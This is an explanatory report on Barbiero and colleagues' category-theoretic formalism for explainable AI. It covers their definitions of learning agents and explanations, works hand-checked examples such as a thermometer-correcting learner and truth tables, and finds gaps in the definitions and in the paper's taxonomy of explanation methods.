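# The Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI by Pietro Barbiero and colleagues

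## Why did the authors want a mathematical theory of explainable AI, and what mathematics did they use?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people. Much of it concerns deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of learned numbers, called parameters, that nobody can read like a set of instructions. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues (2023) proposed a mathematical theory of the whole field. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine, to define learning systems, explaining systems and explanations.

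The theory has to cover XAI methods such as saliency maps, LIME and concept bottleneck models. A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. Programs often compute it from derivatives, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explainer) fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single input, and users typically see the result as a bar chart with one bar per feature. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person would recognise, such as shape or colour, and then predicts the answer from them, so the explanation is part of how the model reaches its answer.

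People in the field call the output of each of these an explanation, but a heat map, a bar chart and a list of concepts are rather different, and it is not obvious what they have in common.

### A field without an agreed definition

Barbiero and colleagues start from the complaint, made in several surveys, that XAI has no common formalism and no formal definitions of its basic notions. Their main example is "explanation", for which they quote three informal definitions.

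The oldest definition comes from Miller (2017), whose *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. That definition covers only the product, and Miller also counts two processes as explanation, the mental work of finding causes and the social work of passing knowledge to somebody else. People who ask why something happened are asking why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't say so. A good answer to "why did the program label this picture a spider instead of a beetle?" is therefore that the animal has eight legs, where a beetle has six.

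Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods for deep learning, call an explanation "additional meta information", produced by the model or an outside algorithm, about how much each input feature mattered to a classification. This definition fits saliency maps and LIME well but logical rules poorly. They then define an "explanation map" E : ℝᵈ → ℝᵈ, which turns an input of d numbers into d relevance scores, so that an image gets a pixel map of its own size. The field therefore had a formula before 2023, but not one general enough to cover explanations of any other shape.

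The third definition comes from *XAI Handbook* by Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), who also wanted to repair the terminology. They collected nine rival definitions of "explanation", from the assignment of causal responsibility to the local approximation of one model by another. They define it as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps somebody understand related matters. Their definition ends with the words "(by a human consumer)", which Barbiero and colleagues leave out when they quote it. The omission matters because Palacio and colleagues hold that a description consumed only by machines is part of a verification system, not an explanation. The formal definition that Barbiero and colleagues give also has no human recipient.

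Palacio and colleagues also separate the process of explaining from its result. They call the thing to explain the *explanandum*, the process of describing it the explanation, and the result the *explanans*. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate XAI methods, adopts these terms and treats an explanation as a function from explanandum to explanans. For example, a network's classification of a picture is the explanandum, and the heat map is the explanans.

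Barbiero and colleagues argue that vague terms in explainable AI may lead to ill-posed questions, cluttered taxonomies and a narrow view of future research, but they don't work through an example. Palacio and colleagues give one from the related study of adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier go wrong. Researchers there proposed many defences without agreeing on what counted as an attack, and others soon showed that many of the defences did not work. This is decent evidence that loose terms can waste effort, but weaker evidence that category theory is the cure, because the remedy in that field was to state plainly what an attacker may know and do.

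Barbiero and colleagues argue for category theory because it centres on processes, and both learning and explaining are processes. Theoretical computer scientists had also used it widely for some time.

### From preprint to conference chapter

The authors posted the first version on arXiv on 27 April 2023, with the subtitle "A Unifying Formalism of Structures and Semantics". In its abstract they promised formal definitions of "all essential terms" in XAI. By the third version, of 17 September 2023, the subtitle was "A Unifying Theory". They now promised to define fewer terms but claimed to be the first to do so rigorously, offering "the first mathematically rigorous definitions of key XAI notions and processes". They also said that their framework promotes the ethical and secure deployment of AI.

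A peer-reviewed version, *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024), with Francesco Giannini as first author, appeared in the proceedings of a conference held in Valletta, Malta, in July 2024 (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Pt III, XAI 2024*, pp. 185–206). Its abstract describes a framework "allowing the rigorous definition" of key notions. It omits the word "first" and the sentence about ethical deployment, and adds a hope that an unambiguous language will help computer scientists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians work together. This seems a fairer account of what a set of definitions can do. The four main claims are nearly the same, including the claim to define "explanation" formally.

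### Categories, functors and string diagrams

The Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI uses category theory to describe the learner and a related theory of logical systems to describe the explanations the learner produces.

A *category* is a collection of objects together with arrows between them, called *morphisms*. Here, an object is a type of data and a morphism is a process with an input type and an output type. In a spam filter, the objects might be e-mails, tables of word counts, and scores between 0 and 1. One morphism, f : E-mail → Counts, counts the words. Another, g : Counts → Score, turns the counts into a score. Because the output type of f matches the input type of g, they compose into a single morphism, f ; g : E-mail → Score, which applies f and then g.

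Composition only has to obey two rules. First, grouping makes no difference, so (f ; g) ; h equals f ; (g ; h). Second, every object X has an *identity* morphism 1_X, a process that returns its input unchanged, so putting it before or after another process has no effect. Sets and functions form a category called Set, and vector spaces and linear maps form another called Vec.

A *functor* F maps one category to another. It sends each object X to an object F(X) and each morphism f : X → Y to a morphism F(f) : F(X) → F(Y), preserving identities and composition, so that F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). Barbiero and colleagues give the example of the functor from Vec to Set that drops the vector structure and keeps only the underlying sets and functions. Another functor, common in programming, sends each type to the type of lists of that type, and each function to the operation that applies it to every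 item in a list. It preserves composition because applying f to every item and then g to every item gives the same list as applying f ; g to every item.

So far, processes can only run one after another. A *monoidal* category also lets them run side by side. It combines f₁ : X₁ → Y₁ and f₂ : X₂ → Y₂ into f₁ × f₂ : X₁ × X₂ → Y₁ × Y₂, which takes a pair and returns a pair. It also has a unit object e, which stands for "no input" or "no output".

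Mathematicians draw such processes as *string diagrams*, with a box for each morphism and a wire for each object. If f₁ and f₂ sit on separate wires, running f₁ first, running f₂ first and running both at once all give the same result. In the diagram, changing the order means sliding a box along its wire. A theorem guarantees that bending wires and sliding boxes in this way never changes the process the diagram represents, so one can prove equations by redrawing diagrams. This is a large part of the formalism's appeal to anyone who already thinks of a neural network as boxes and arrows.

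### Copying, feedback and time

A learner uses its parameters twice, first to make a prediction and then to work out the next parameters. A *Cartesian* category can represent this reuse because every object X has a copying morphism ν_X : X → X × X. Every object also has a discarding morphism ε_X : X → e.

Copying has to satisfy a condition that is easy to pass over. For every f : X → Y,

f ; ν_Y = ν_X ; (f × f).

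The condition is that running a process once and copying the result must be the same as copying the input and running the process on each copy. Any function meets this condition, but a coin toss doesn't, because two copies of one toss always agree and two separate tosses often differ. LIME draws random samples around the input it explains, so it fits into a category with this condition only if the modeller treats the random numbers as another input.

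Training also involves a loop, in which the parameters that come out of one step go into the next. A *feedback* category has an operation for closing loops. It takes a process with an extra input and an extra output of the same kind S, connects the output back to the input, and returns a process in which the loop is internal:

from X × F(S) → Y × S to X → Y.

F is a functor. In the paper's setting it is a delay, so the stored value that enters at each step is the one that left at the previous step. A running total is one of the simplest examples. At each step, the process adds the new number to the stored total, outputs the sum, and stores it. Given 3, 1 and 4, it returns 3, 4 and 8. An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs need not know about the stored total.

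*Cartesian streams* describe the same behaviour from the outside. An object is an endless list of types, X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, one for each moment. A morphism is a family of functions, one per moment,

fₙ : X₀ × … × Xₙ → Yₙ,

so the output at step n may depend on every input up to that step and on none that comes later. For the running total, fₙ adds up the first n + 1 numbers.

Composing f with a second stream, g, requires the whole history of f's outputs, not only the latest. Suppose g subtracts the previous total from the current one, which should recover the original numbers. To return the final 4, g needs both 4 and 8. The definition of composition therefore copies the input history at each step, sends one copy to the function for the current moment, and uses the other to recompute the earlier outputs.

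A small learner shows why this suits machine learning. It has one parameter w, starting at 0, and predicts wx for an input x. After each example with correct answer y, it adds 0.1 × (y − wx) × x to w, which is one step of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error. The first example is x = 2, y = 6, so the prediction is 0 and w becomes 1.2. The second is x = 1, y = 3, so the prediction is 1.2 and w becomes 1.38. The second prediction depends on the first example only through w. Once the loop is closed, w is hidden inside the learner. The learner is then a stream that takes in examples and outputs predictions, each a function of the history so far.

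Elena Di Lavore, one of the six authors, had proved with two other colleagues in 2022 that Cartesian streams form a feedback category, so the two descriptions are compatible. Barbiero and colleagues credit the idea of modelling gradient-based learning with streams to a 2019 paper by Sprunger and Katsumata. They also draw on Cruttwell and colleagues, whose 2022 categorical account of gradient-based learning uses *lenses*, structures that encode a process with a single stage. Barbiero and colleagues preferred streams because streams keep track of time steps, and because the team wanted to include learners that do not use gradients.

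The last piece is the *free category*, which serves as a template. To build one, a mathematician names some objects and morphisms, then adds everything that composition, copying and feedback can make from them, imposing only the equations that the rules require. The result is like the algebraic expression (a + b)c, which has a single value once somebody chooses a, b and c. Here, the equivalent of choosing values is choosing a functor, which assigns a concrete type to each named object and a concrete process to each named morphism. Those assignments determine the rest. The paper's template for a learner is a free category, and in the appendix Barbiero and colleagues say that its objects "act as empty boxes". This makes the theory general, but it also raises the worry that the template rules out very little.

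### Institutions, or what a logic is in general

To specify what an explainer may output, the authors also used *institutions*, a concept from the 1980s. In their 1992 journal article *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall were responding to what they called a "population explosion" among the logical systems in computer science, where nearly every theorem-proving program had its own logic. They wanted to define logical systems in general, so that results about specifications and programs would not have to be proved again for each one.

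Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is enough to show the four ingredients. A *signature*, written Σ, is a vocabulary. Let Σ contain three symbols, *flies*, *animal* and *plane*, adapted from an example in the categorical paper. The *sentences* over Σ are the well-formed expressions that one can build from the symbols, such as

flies ∧ ¬animal → plane,

One example of a sentence is "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". A *model* here is a possible state of affairs, not a machine-learning model. In this example, a model assigns true or false to each of the three symbols (flies, animal and plane), so there are eight possible models. A model *satisfies* a sentence, written ⊨, when the sentence is true in that model. Seven of the eight models satisfy the example sentence. The eighth describes something that flies but is neither an animal nor a plane, such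 as a kite.

An institution also contains translations between vocabularies, called signature morphisms. Let ρ send the three English words to the Italian *vola*, *animale* and *aereo*, in a larger vocabulary Σ′ that also contains *scuro*, "dark". Sentences travel forwards, by substitution. Models travel backwards: given true-or-false values for the four Italian words, one finds the value of *flies* by looking up *vola*, and ignores *scuro*. The condition that ties everything together is

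M′ ⊨_Σ′ ρ(e) if and only if ρ(M′) ⊨_Σ e,

for every sentence e over Σ and every model M′ of Σ′. (The appendix of the September 2023 version has Σ in both places, which is a misprint.) A translated sentence is true in a situation exactly when the original is true in the same situation as the old vocabulary describes it. Truth, in short, survives a change of notation.

Barbiero and colleagues write that Tarski and Goguen and Burstall "proved" this invariance. Goguen and Burstall instead make it the main requirement in their definition of an institution, so it has to be checked separately for each logic. A translation that meets the condition preserves truth but can still lose information, which matters for any claim that one form of explanation converts into another. Suppose a translation sends both *flies* and *animal* to a single symbol p, and *plane* to q. The sentence becomes p ∧ ¬p → q,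 which is true in every model and so has no content. The condition still holds, because every model of the new vocabulary, when read back into the old one, gives *flies* and *animal* the same value, and the original sentence is true in all such cases.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, institutions lean towards the side of logic that studies models, and logicians who work on syntax and proofs have criticised them for it. The four ingredients specify which sentences are true in which models, but not how to derive one sentence from another. Barbiero and colleagues were attracted to the split between sentences and models because it gave them two possible kinds of explanation. They came up with the step of attaching that split to a learner in a feedback category, so that the learner produces sentences or models alongside its predictions.

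## How does the paper define a learning agent and an explanation?

In Definitions 3.1 to 3.5, Barbiero and colleagues describe a system that learns and produces a second output alongside its predictions. Definition 4.3 then states what that second output must consist of to count as an explanation. Most of the mathematics describes the learner, and rather little of it constrains the explanation.

### The template

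Definition 3.1 introduces XLearn, the free category that serves as the template for every learner. Its named objects are X for inputs, Y for predictions, Y* for the correct answers that a teacher supplies, P for parameters and E for explanations. It has two named morphisms:

η : X × P → Y × E

∇ : Y* × Y × P → P

The *explainer* η takes an input and the current parameters, and returns a prediction and an explanation. The *optimizer* ∇ takes the correct answer, the prediction and the current parameters, and returns new parameters.

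The main text of the September 2023 version has only four types because it uses Y for both predictions and correct answers. The appendix gives correct answers their own type, Y*, which the theory needs to describe unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning has no correct answers, so the appendix maps Y* to a set with one element, while Y can still map to a set of any size. A functor maps each object to a single object, so it could not do this if predictions and correct answers had the same type.

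By its type, η outputs the prediction and the explanation together, and the template has no wire from one to the other. A particular explainer may well compute its explanation from its prediction, but nothing in XLearn requires a connection between them.

### One round of learning

Definition 3.2 joins the boxes into the *abstract explaining learning agent*, α:

α = ↺_P( (1_{Y*×X} × ν_P) ; (1_{Y*} × η × 1_P) ; (1_{Y*×Y} × ε_E × 1_P) ; ∇ )

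Read from left to right, the formula describes an agent that copies the parameters (ν_P), makes a prediction with one copy (η), discards the explanation (ε_E) and updates the other copy (∇). Each 1 leaves a wire unchanged, and ↺_P closes the feedback loop.

Take a program that corrects a faulty thermometer. Its only parameter is a correction b, which starts at 0. Given a reading x, it predicts that the true temperature is x + b. Once it receives the true temperature, it adds half the remaining error to b. It also outputs a sentence about the thermometer, either *low* ("the thermometer reads low") if b is above 0 or ¬*low* otherwise. Suppose the thermometer always reads two degrees low and shows 20 and then 15.

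| Step | Types on the wires | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Y*, X, P | 22, 20, 0 | 17, 15, 1 |
| Copy the parameters | Y*, X, P, P | 22, 20, 0, 0 | 17, 15, 1, 1 |
| Predict and explain | Y*, Y, E, P | 22, 20, ¬*low*, 0 | 17, 16, *low*, 1 |
| Discard the explanation | Y*, Y, P | 22, 20, 0 | 17, 16, 1 |
| Update | P | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent discards the explanation before it updates its parameters, so the explanation doesn't affect what the program learns. Barbiero and colleagues point out that explanations can still improve indirectly, because they depend on the same parameters as the predictions. To train the explanations directly, one can let Y be the type of explanations, and the optimizer then compares them with reference explanations. For methods without training, the paper uses an optimizer that returns the parameters unchanged, whatever the correct answer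 and the prediction are.

This definition has a few gaps, found by checking the types by hand for this report and not taken from published criticism. The smallest is a slip in the printed formula, which lacks the 1_P in its third step. The formula above restores the 1_P because, without it, the spare copy of the parameters never reaches the optimizer.

The template also lacks a starting value for the parameter. *Monoidal Streams for Dataflow Programming* (Di Lavore, de Felice and Román, 2022) sets out the theory of feedback that the paper relies on. In that theory, a process begins with its memory empty, so the loop delivers nothing at the first moment, when η already needs a parameter. The template therefore needs one more box, of type F(P) → P, which supplies the starting value at the first moment and afterwards passes on whatever the loop delivers. For the thermometer, that box supplies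 b = 0.

A more awkward gap is that the definition as printed does not quite cover ordinary gradient descent, because the optimizer never receives the input. This doesn't matter for the thermometer program, where the right change to b depends only on the error. But the small learner of the previous section, which predicts wx, changes w by 0.1 × (y − wx) × x. It begins with w = 0, so for a correct answer of 6 the optimizer receives the numbers 6, 0 and 0. If the input was 2, w should become 1.2, and if the input was 3, w should become 1.8. No function can return both values from the same three numbers. Neural networks have the same problem, since the gradient of a network's error generally depends on the input. Either adding X to the optimizer's inputs or letting Y carry a copy of the input along with the prediction would fix this.

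### Filling in the template

So far α is only a pattern of boxes and wires. Definition 3.3 turns it into a working system through an *agent translator*, a functor T from XLearn to the category of Cartesian streams over sets. The functor must preserve copying, discarding and feedback.

For the thermometer, T sends X, Y, Y* and P to the infinite list (ℝ, ℝ, ℝ, …), since readings, temperatures and corrections are all real numbers, and it sends E to an infinite list of sets of sentences. It sends η to the function that takes (x, b) and returns x + b and a sentence, and ∇ to the function that takes (y*, y, b) and returns b + (y* − y)/2. Because XLearn is free, these choices determine the rest of T.

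A translator may also choose a different function at each moment, or functions that depend on earlier inputs. Barbiero and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this makes it possible to define any real-world learning setting and learning agent. That seems plausible with the repairs above, but mainly because a translator can use any sets and any functions of the right shape.

Definition 3.4 covers systems that do not explain. If T sends E to ({\*}, {\*}, …), where {\*} is a one-element set, then T(α) is a *learning agent*. An output with only one possible value carries no information, so a pair of a prediction and \* amounts to the prediction alone. In this case, the authors call T(η) simply a *model*.

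Definition 3.5 uses institutions to define learning agents that do explain. Sen(Σ) is the set of all sentences over a vocabulary Σ, and Mod(Σ) is the collection of all its models, in the logician's sense of "model". The vocabulary can belong to any institution. The agent T(α) is a *syntactic explaining learning agent* if T sends E to Sen(Σ) at every moment, and a *semantic explaining learning agent* if T sends E to Mod(Σ) at every moment. The thermometer program is syntactic, with *low* as its only symbol. A semantic version would output an assignment, either "*low* is true" or "*low* is false".

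Barbiero and colleagues write that an explaining agent outputs a non-empty explanation, whereas a learning agent outputs none, but their definitions don't enforce this. In propositional logic, one may choose a vocabulary with no symbols. Mod(Σ), the set of models, then has exactly one element, the assignment that assigns nothing, so every learning agent under Definition 3.4 is also a semantic explaining agent under Definition 3.5. Excluding vocabularies with only one model would fix this, but it would do little about the larger problem of uninformative explanations.

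### What comes out of the agent

The thermometer program should output the temperatures 20 and 16, but under Definition 3.2 as written, it outputs nothing. This is also a calculation from the printed definitions, not an objection from the literature.

The chain inside the loop ends with ∇, whose only output is P. Feedback then connects P back to the start, and whatever goes round the loop is no longer an output of the whole process. In α nothing else comes out, so what remains is a morphism

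α : Y* × X → e,

where e is the unit object, meaning "no output".

Cartesian categories have only one such morphism. Discarding obeys a rule like the one for copying: for every f : A → B, running f and discarding the result is the same as discarding the input, or f ; ε_B = ε_A. If B is already e, there is nothing left to discard, and the rule reduces to f = ε_A. Hence

α = ε_{Y*×X}.

The abstract agent equals the process that throws away its inputs and correct answers. A translator preserves this equation, so the thermometer program is the same morphism as a large neural network that takes the same readings and correct answers, and as a version of itself without explanations. Definitions 3.4 and 3.5 classify the morphism T(α), so a single morphism can be a learning agent under one translator and an explaining agent under another.

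What tells these systems apart is the translator, which records the explainer, the optimizer and the type of explanation. One could therefore define an agent as α together with a translator. Alternatively, one could amend α so that it copies each prediction before the optimizer uses it, and sends the prediction and the explanation out of the loop. The amended agent has type

Y* × X → Y × E,

and for the thermometer it outputs (20, ¬*low*) and then (16, *low*). This is presumably what the authors have in mind, since they speak throughout of agents that produce predictions and explanations.

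The amended agent's parameters are still hidden. For example, Di Lavore and colleagues count two random walks as the same process even though one stores its current position and the other its next position. Likewise, a thermometer program that stores 2b and halves it before use is equal to one that stores b. This is sensible if only behaviour matters, but some explanation methods inspect the parameters, and those methods still need the translator after the amendment.

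This problem has little effect on the paper's later examples, because Barbiero and colleagues describe them by listing the types and functions that a translator chooses, and none requires comparing two agents as morphisms. But category theory is attractive partly because it defines exactly when two processes are equal, and under the printed definition of an agent, that notion of equality is useless.

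### What counts as an explanation

Definition 4.3 supplies the formal meaning of "explanation". It starts from a vocabulary Σ in some institution and a concrete explainer

η̂ : 𝒳 × 𝒫 → 𝒴 × ℰ,

where the script letters stand for the types that the translator has chosen, so that ℰ = T(E). An explanation ℰ in the language Σ is then either a set of Σ-sentences, which makes it a *syntactic explanation*, or a model of a set of Σ-sentences, which makes it a *semantic explanation*.

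The authors illustrate this with an explainer that labels things as planes, birds and so on. The vocabulary contains *flies*, *animal*, *plane*, *dark colour* and possibly more. The explainer might output the familiar sentence

flies ∧ ¬animal → plane,

which is a syntactic explanation. For the semantic explanation, they propose the truth function of this sentence, meaning the rule that gives its truth value in every possible case. With the three symbols that occur in the sentence, the table has eight rows.

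| flies | animal | plane | flies ∧ ¬animal | whole sentence | an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true | none in reality |
| true | true | false | false | true | a sparrow |
| true | false | true | true | true | an airliner in the air |
| true | false | false | true | **false** | a kite |
| false | true | true | false | true | none in reality |
| false | true | false | false | true | a dog |
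| false | false | true | false | true | a plane that no longer flies |
| false | false | false | false | true | a teapot |

As before, the sentence is false only for the kite. It is automatically true wherever its "if" part is false, so we learn nothing from it about sparrows, dogs or teapots. Adding *dark colour* would double the table to sixteen rows without changing the pattern, because colour does not occur in the sentence.

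This example does not fit the definition it is meant to illustrate. In propositional logic, a model is one assignment of truth values, which is one row of the table, while the truth function is the whole table. Taken literally, Definition 4.3 would make a semantic explanation of why the program called something a plane a single row, such as "it flies, it is not an animal, it is a plane". That row describes the case but gives no rule for getting from the features to the label.

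The whole table does contain the rule, but it loses the direction. Consider the sentence

flies ∧ ¬plane → animal,

or "if it flies and is not a plane, it is an animal". It too is false only for the kite, so it has exactly the same truth table. Yet somebody would offer the original sentence to explain the label "plane", and this one to explain the label "animal". The syntactic explanation keeps that difference and the truth function erases it. Since people who ask why usually have a particular outcome in mind, as Miller argued, this is a real loss.

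Definition 4.3 also does not distinguish a single explanation from the set of all possible explanations. It gives the name "explanation" to ℰ, the type of the explainer's second output. For a syntactic agent, Definition 3.5 makes that type Sen(Σ), the set of *every* sentence in the language. Taken literally, this means that the thermometer program's explanation is the same for every temperature reading and contains both *low* and ¬*low*. The plane example shows that an explanation is meant to be one sentence that the explainer returns for an input. It would be clearer to call ℰ the explanation space and reserve "explanation" for one of its elements.

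Even then, the definitions differ over whether an explanation is one sentence or a set of sentences. In propositional logic this hardly matters for finite sets, since joining the sentences with "and" makes them a single sentence.

### An explainer that always outputs "p or not p"

Suppose someone adds a second output to any trained classifier, and that output is always the sentence p ∨ ¬p. Because this is a well-formed sentence of propositional logic, the system is a syntactic explaining learning agent under the paper's definitions, and p ∨ ¬p is a syntactic explanation of each of its answers. The contradiction p ∧ ¬p would also qualify, and one fixed assignment of truth values would qualify as a semantic explanation.

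The trick works because Definition 4.3 restricts only the form of the output. An explanation can therefore be false. The thermometer program's first output, ¬*low*, counts as an explanation even though the thermometer reads two degrees low. An explanation also need not reflect how the program works. Suppose a classifier calls every dark object a plane and outputs "flies and not animal implies plane" each time. If it is shown a dark airliner, it gives the right label and a sentence that is true of the airliner but unrelated to how it chose the label. The definition also sets no limit on length, so a sentence too long for anyone to read still qualifies.

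An institution can express at least one of the missing conditions. One could use its satisfaction relation ⊨ to require every explanation to be true in the model that describes the case. That would exclude the contradiction and the thermometer's mistake, but not p ∨ ¬p, which is true in every model, or the misleading sentence about the airliner. A definition that excluded those too would have to compare the sentence with the classifier's behaviour on other inputs and require that the sentence could have been false. Three of the paper's six authors later went some way in this direction in *Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025), which asked that explanations be coherent with the model and faithful to it.

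Barbiero and colleagues present the breadth of their definition of an explanation as a strength. They argue that sentences and models can express "any form of statement related to the explaining learning agent" and its inputs and outputs, so the definition covers the three informal ones they started from. An answer to a why-question or a description of facts can be a sentence, and feature relevance scores can be a model that assigns a value to each feature. The authors also hope that signature morphisms, which translate explanations from one agent's vocabulary into another's, could help in studying communication between agents.

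The reply is right that all these explanations fit the formal definition, but this shows only that a good explanation *can* have the required form. The formal definition admits everything that the informal ones admit, but also a great deal that they exclude, because they require more than form. For example, "p or not p" meets none of the informal requirements. It doesn't answer any why-question about a tumour (Miller), help anyone understand the diagnosis (Palacio and colleagues), or give any information about which features mattered (Das and Rad).

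A programmer would recognise Definition 4.3 as a type declaration. A sorting program takes a list and returns a list, but a program that always returns the empty list has the same type. Types are still useful because they let programmers connect programs safely and state what else a correct program must do. The type Barbiero and colleagues give explainers is useful in this way, but it is too weak to be a definition of "explanation", which is how they present it.

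## What does the framework claim to unify, and do the claims hold?

Barbiero and colleagues claim that their framework models existing learning schemes, gives taxonomies of explanation methods a theoretical basis, and highlights aspects of explanations that researchers commonly overlook. The arXiv version supports these claims with definitions and examples, but proves no theorems of its own and reports no experiments. An early passage refers ahead to "Theorem 4.1 and 4.2", but the items with those numbers are examples. A paper of definitions doesn't need theorems, but without them the claims depend on how well the examples support them.

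The authors acknowledge that people still dispute the meaning of "explanation" in philosophy, epistemology and psychology as well as in AI. They also acknowledge that readers have to engage with abstract mathematics, but expect a comprehensive theory to be worth the effort. Neither limitation affects whether the examples fit the definitions. The objections come from checks by hand unless a source is named.

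### Learning schemes

Encoding a learner means choosing what the template's types and boxes stand for. The main example is a multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network that passes numbers through successive layers of weighted sums. At every moment the input is a list of n numbers, the prediction and the correct answer are lists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and the parameters are a list of p numbers. The explanation type has a single element. The explainer η̂ is the same network at every moment, and the optimizer ∇̂ is Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each step. Streams suit Adam rather well because they give it access to the whole history, so the running averages need no type of their own.

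Recurrent neural networks store information about earlier inputs in a hidden state. The main text encodes these networks by letting η̂ depend on earlier inputs, and treats transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in the same way. The appendix instead keeps η̂ fixed and adds the hidden state to both its input and its output. That version is incomplete because the agent's only feedback loop carries parameters, so the hidden state isn't returned for the next step. A modeller could fix this by storing the hidden state among the parameters and having the optimizer pass it on.

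In neural architecture search, a program tries different network designs and keeps the ones that work. Barbiero and colleagues represent this as a learner that uses a different network at each step, again with Adam as the optimizer. The design changes, but the search is missing because nothing in the example selects the next design based on how well earlier ones did. To capture the search, the parameters would have to include a description of the design, and the optimizer would have to update that too.

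For a concept bottleneck model, Barbiero and colleagues split η̂ into a concept predictor, which might turn a photograph into wing colour and beak shape, and a task predictor, which turns those into a species. The printed definition gives concepts and classes the same type, 𝒴, which it describes as the set of classes, so it has no place for the concept labels that such models usually learn from. Letting both 𝒴 and 𝒴\* consist of (concepts, class) pairs would solve this.

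All these repairs are easy, which shows that the template is flexible, but such a flexible template can also miss important differences. In the appendix's table of general learning schemes, supervised learning and continual learning have identical rows. Continual learning means learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. People study it separately because not forgetting is difficult, but the encoding does not record this difference from supervised learning.

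### What the optimizer needs to know

The perceptron example fails as printed, because the optimizer never receives the input. The learner that predicts wx ran into this problem at w = 0, and one might suspect that the zero was to blame. So take a classifier with two weights, both equal to 1. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is log loss, which for a correct answer of 0 is −log(1 − prediction). Its gradient with respect to the weights is

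(prediction − correct answer) × input.

| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | (0.731, 0) | (0, 0.731) |
| What the optimizer receives | 0, 0.731, (1, 1) | 0, 0.731, (1, 1) |
| Weights after one Adam step of size 0.1 | (0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9) |

The optimizer would have to return different weights for identical data in the two cases, which no function can do. The history doesn't help either, since this may be the first step.

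The framework fits unsupervised learning less well, because there the optimizer doesn't receive a correct answer either. For example, k-means is a standard method for sorting data into clusters. The version that handles one point at a time assigns each new point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves that centre towards the point. An optimizer that receives only the cluster's number and the current centres cannot compute which way to move the centre.

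The repairs already mentioned work here too. Adding X to the optimizer's inputs gives it the type

∇ : Y\* × X × Y × P → P.

Carrying the input in 𝒴 instead leaves the template alone, at the cost of calling something a prediction that is only partly one.

Earlier categorical work already had the missing wire. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, gave their learners an update function U : P × A × B → P, where A is the type of inputs and B the type of correct answers. For gradient descent with step size ε and total error E, it is

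U(p, a, b) = p − ε∇ₚE(p, a, b).

This function doesn't need the prediction, because it can recompute the prediction from p and a. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) extends the conference paper on lenses that Barbiero and colleagues drew on. Its learners have a backward map of type P × A × B′ → P′ × A′, which also takes the input. The missing X therefore looks like an oversight, and the claim to cover common learning schemes holds once X is added.

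Comparison with older work helps in judging how much the claim is worth. Fong and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the error function, gradient descent respects composition. Joining two parts of a network and then deriving the update rule gives the same result as deriving a rule for each part and joining the resulting learners. This requires each learner to pass back a "request", an input that would have suited it better, which serves as the correct answer for the learner before it. Cruttwell and colleagues built networks, loss functions, learning rates and optimizers, including Adam, out of one kind of part. They also wrote a Python library based on this work and used it to train a classifier of handwritten digits, which was as accurate as the equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream deep-learning library.

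In XLearn, by contrast, the whole network is one box and the whole of Adam is another. The translator fills each box with a finished program, and the theory does not describe how the program's parts work together. This is enough to provide a common notation, which is useful for attaching explainers to many kinds of learner. But the older theories provide much more for gradient-based learning, and the phrase "model existing learning schemes and architectures" doesn't convey the difference.

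### A taxonomy by access

Surveys of explainable AI classify methods in several competing ways. Barbiero and colleagues object that these taxonomies rest mainly on subjective preferences, and propose one based on their own definitions. They take the kinds of method from the same surveys, but define each by what the explainer takes as input. If the model to explain is μ̂ : 𝒳 × 𝒫 → 𝒴, the explainer is a separate function η̂ : 𝒳′ × 𝒫′ → 𝒴′ × ℰ′ with its own types, and its kind depends on 𝒳′.

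| Kind of explainer | Informal meaning | Input 𝒳′ | Methods the paper lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | explains a model after training | 𝒴 × 𝒳 × 𝒫 | saliency maps, LIME |
| Intrinsic | learns and explains at the same time | entries of a database | decision trees, linear models |
| Model-agnostic | ignores how the model works inside | 𝒴 × 𝒳 | LIME |
| Model-specific | depends on the model's design or parameters | 𝒴 × 𝒳 × 𝒫 | saliency maps, all intrinsic explainers |
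| Forward-based | uses the model's parameters | 𝒳″ × 𝒫 | RISE |
| Backward-based | uses gradients | 𝒳″ × h(𝒫) | Grad-CAM |

Here 𝒳″ stands for any further data, and h(𝒫) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the model's score changes. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses gradients to produce a heat map.

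Sorting methods by access is a good idea. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model through an online service that returns answers but keeps the model's parameters secret. Its staff could tell from the input type alone which explainers they can run. Types also give an ordering, because anyone with 𝒴 × 𝒳 × 𝒫 can discard 𝒫 and run any method that needs only 𝒴 × 𝒳. A taxonomy based on the purpose or look of an explanation doesn't offer this.

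The execution is less good. The definitions give post-hoc and model-specific explainers the same input type, and so do not separate two kinds that the surveys treat as different. The only other difference is the phrase "given a trained model" in the post-hoc definition, and a type does not express when training happened. The paper also counts every intrinsic explainer as model-specific, but a decision tree explains itself, so there is no second model whose outputs and parameters it could take as input.

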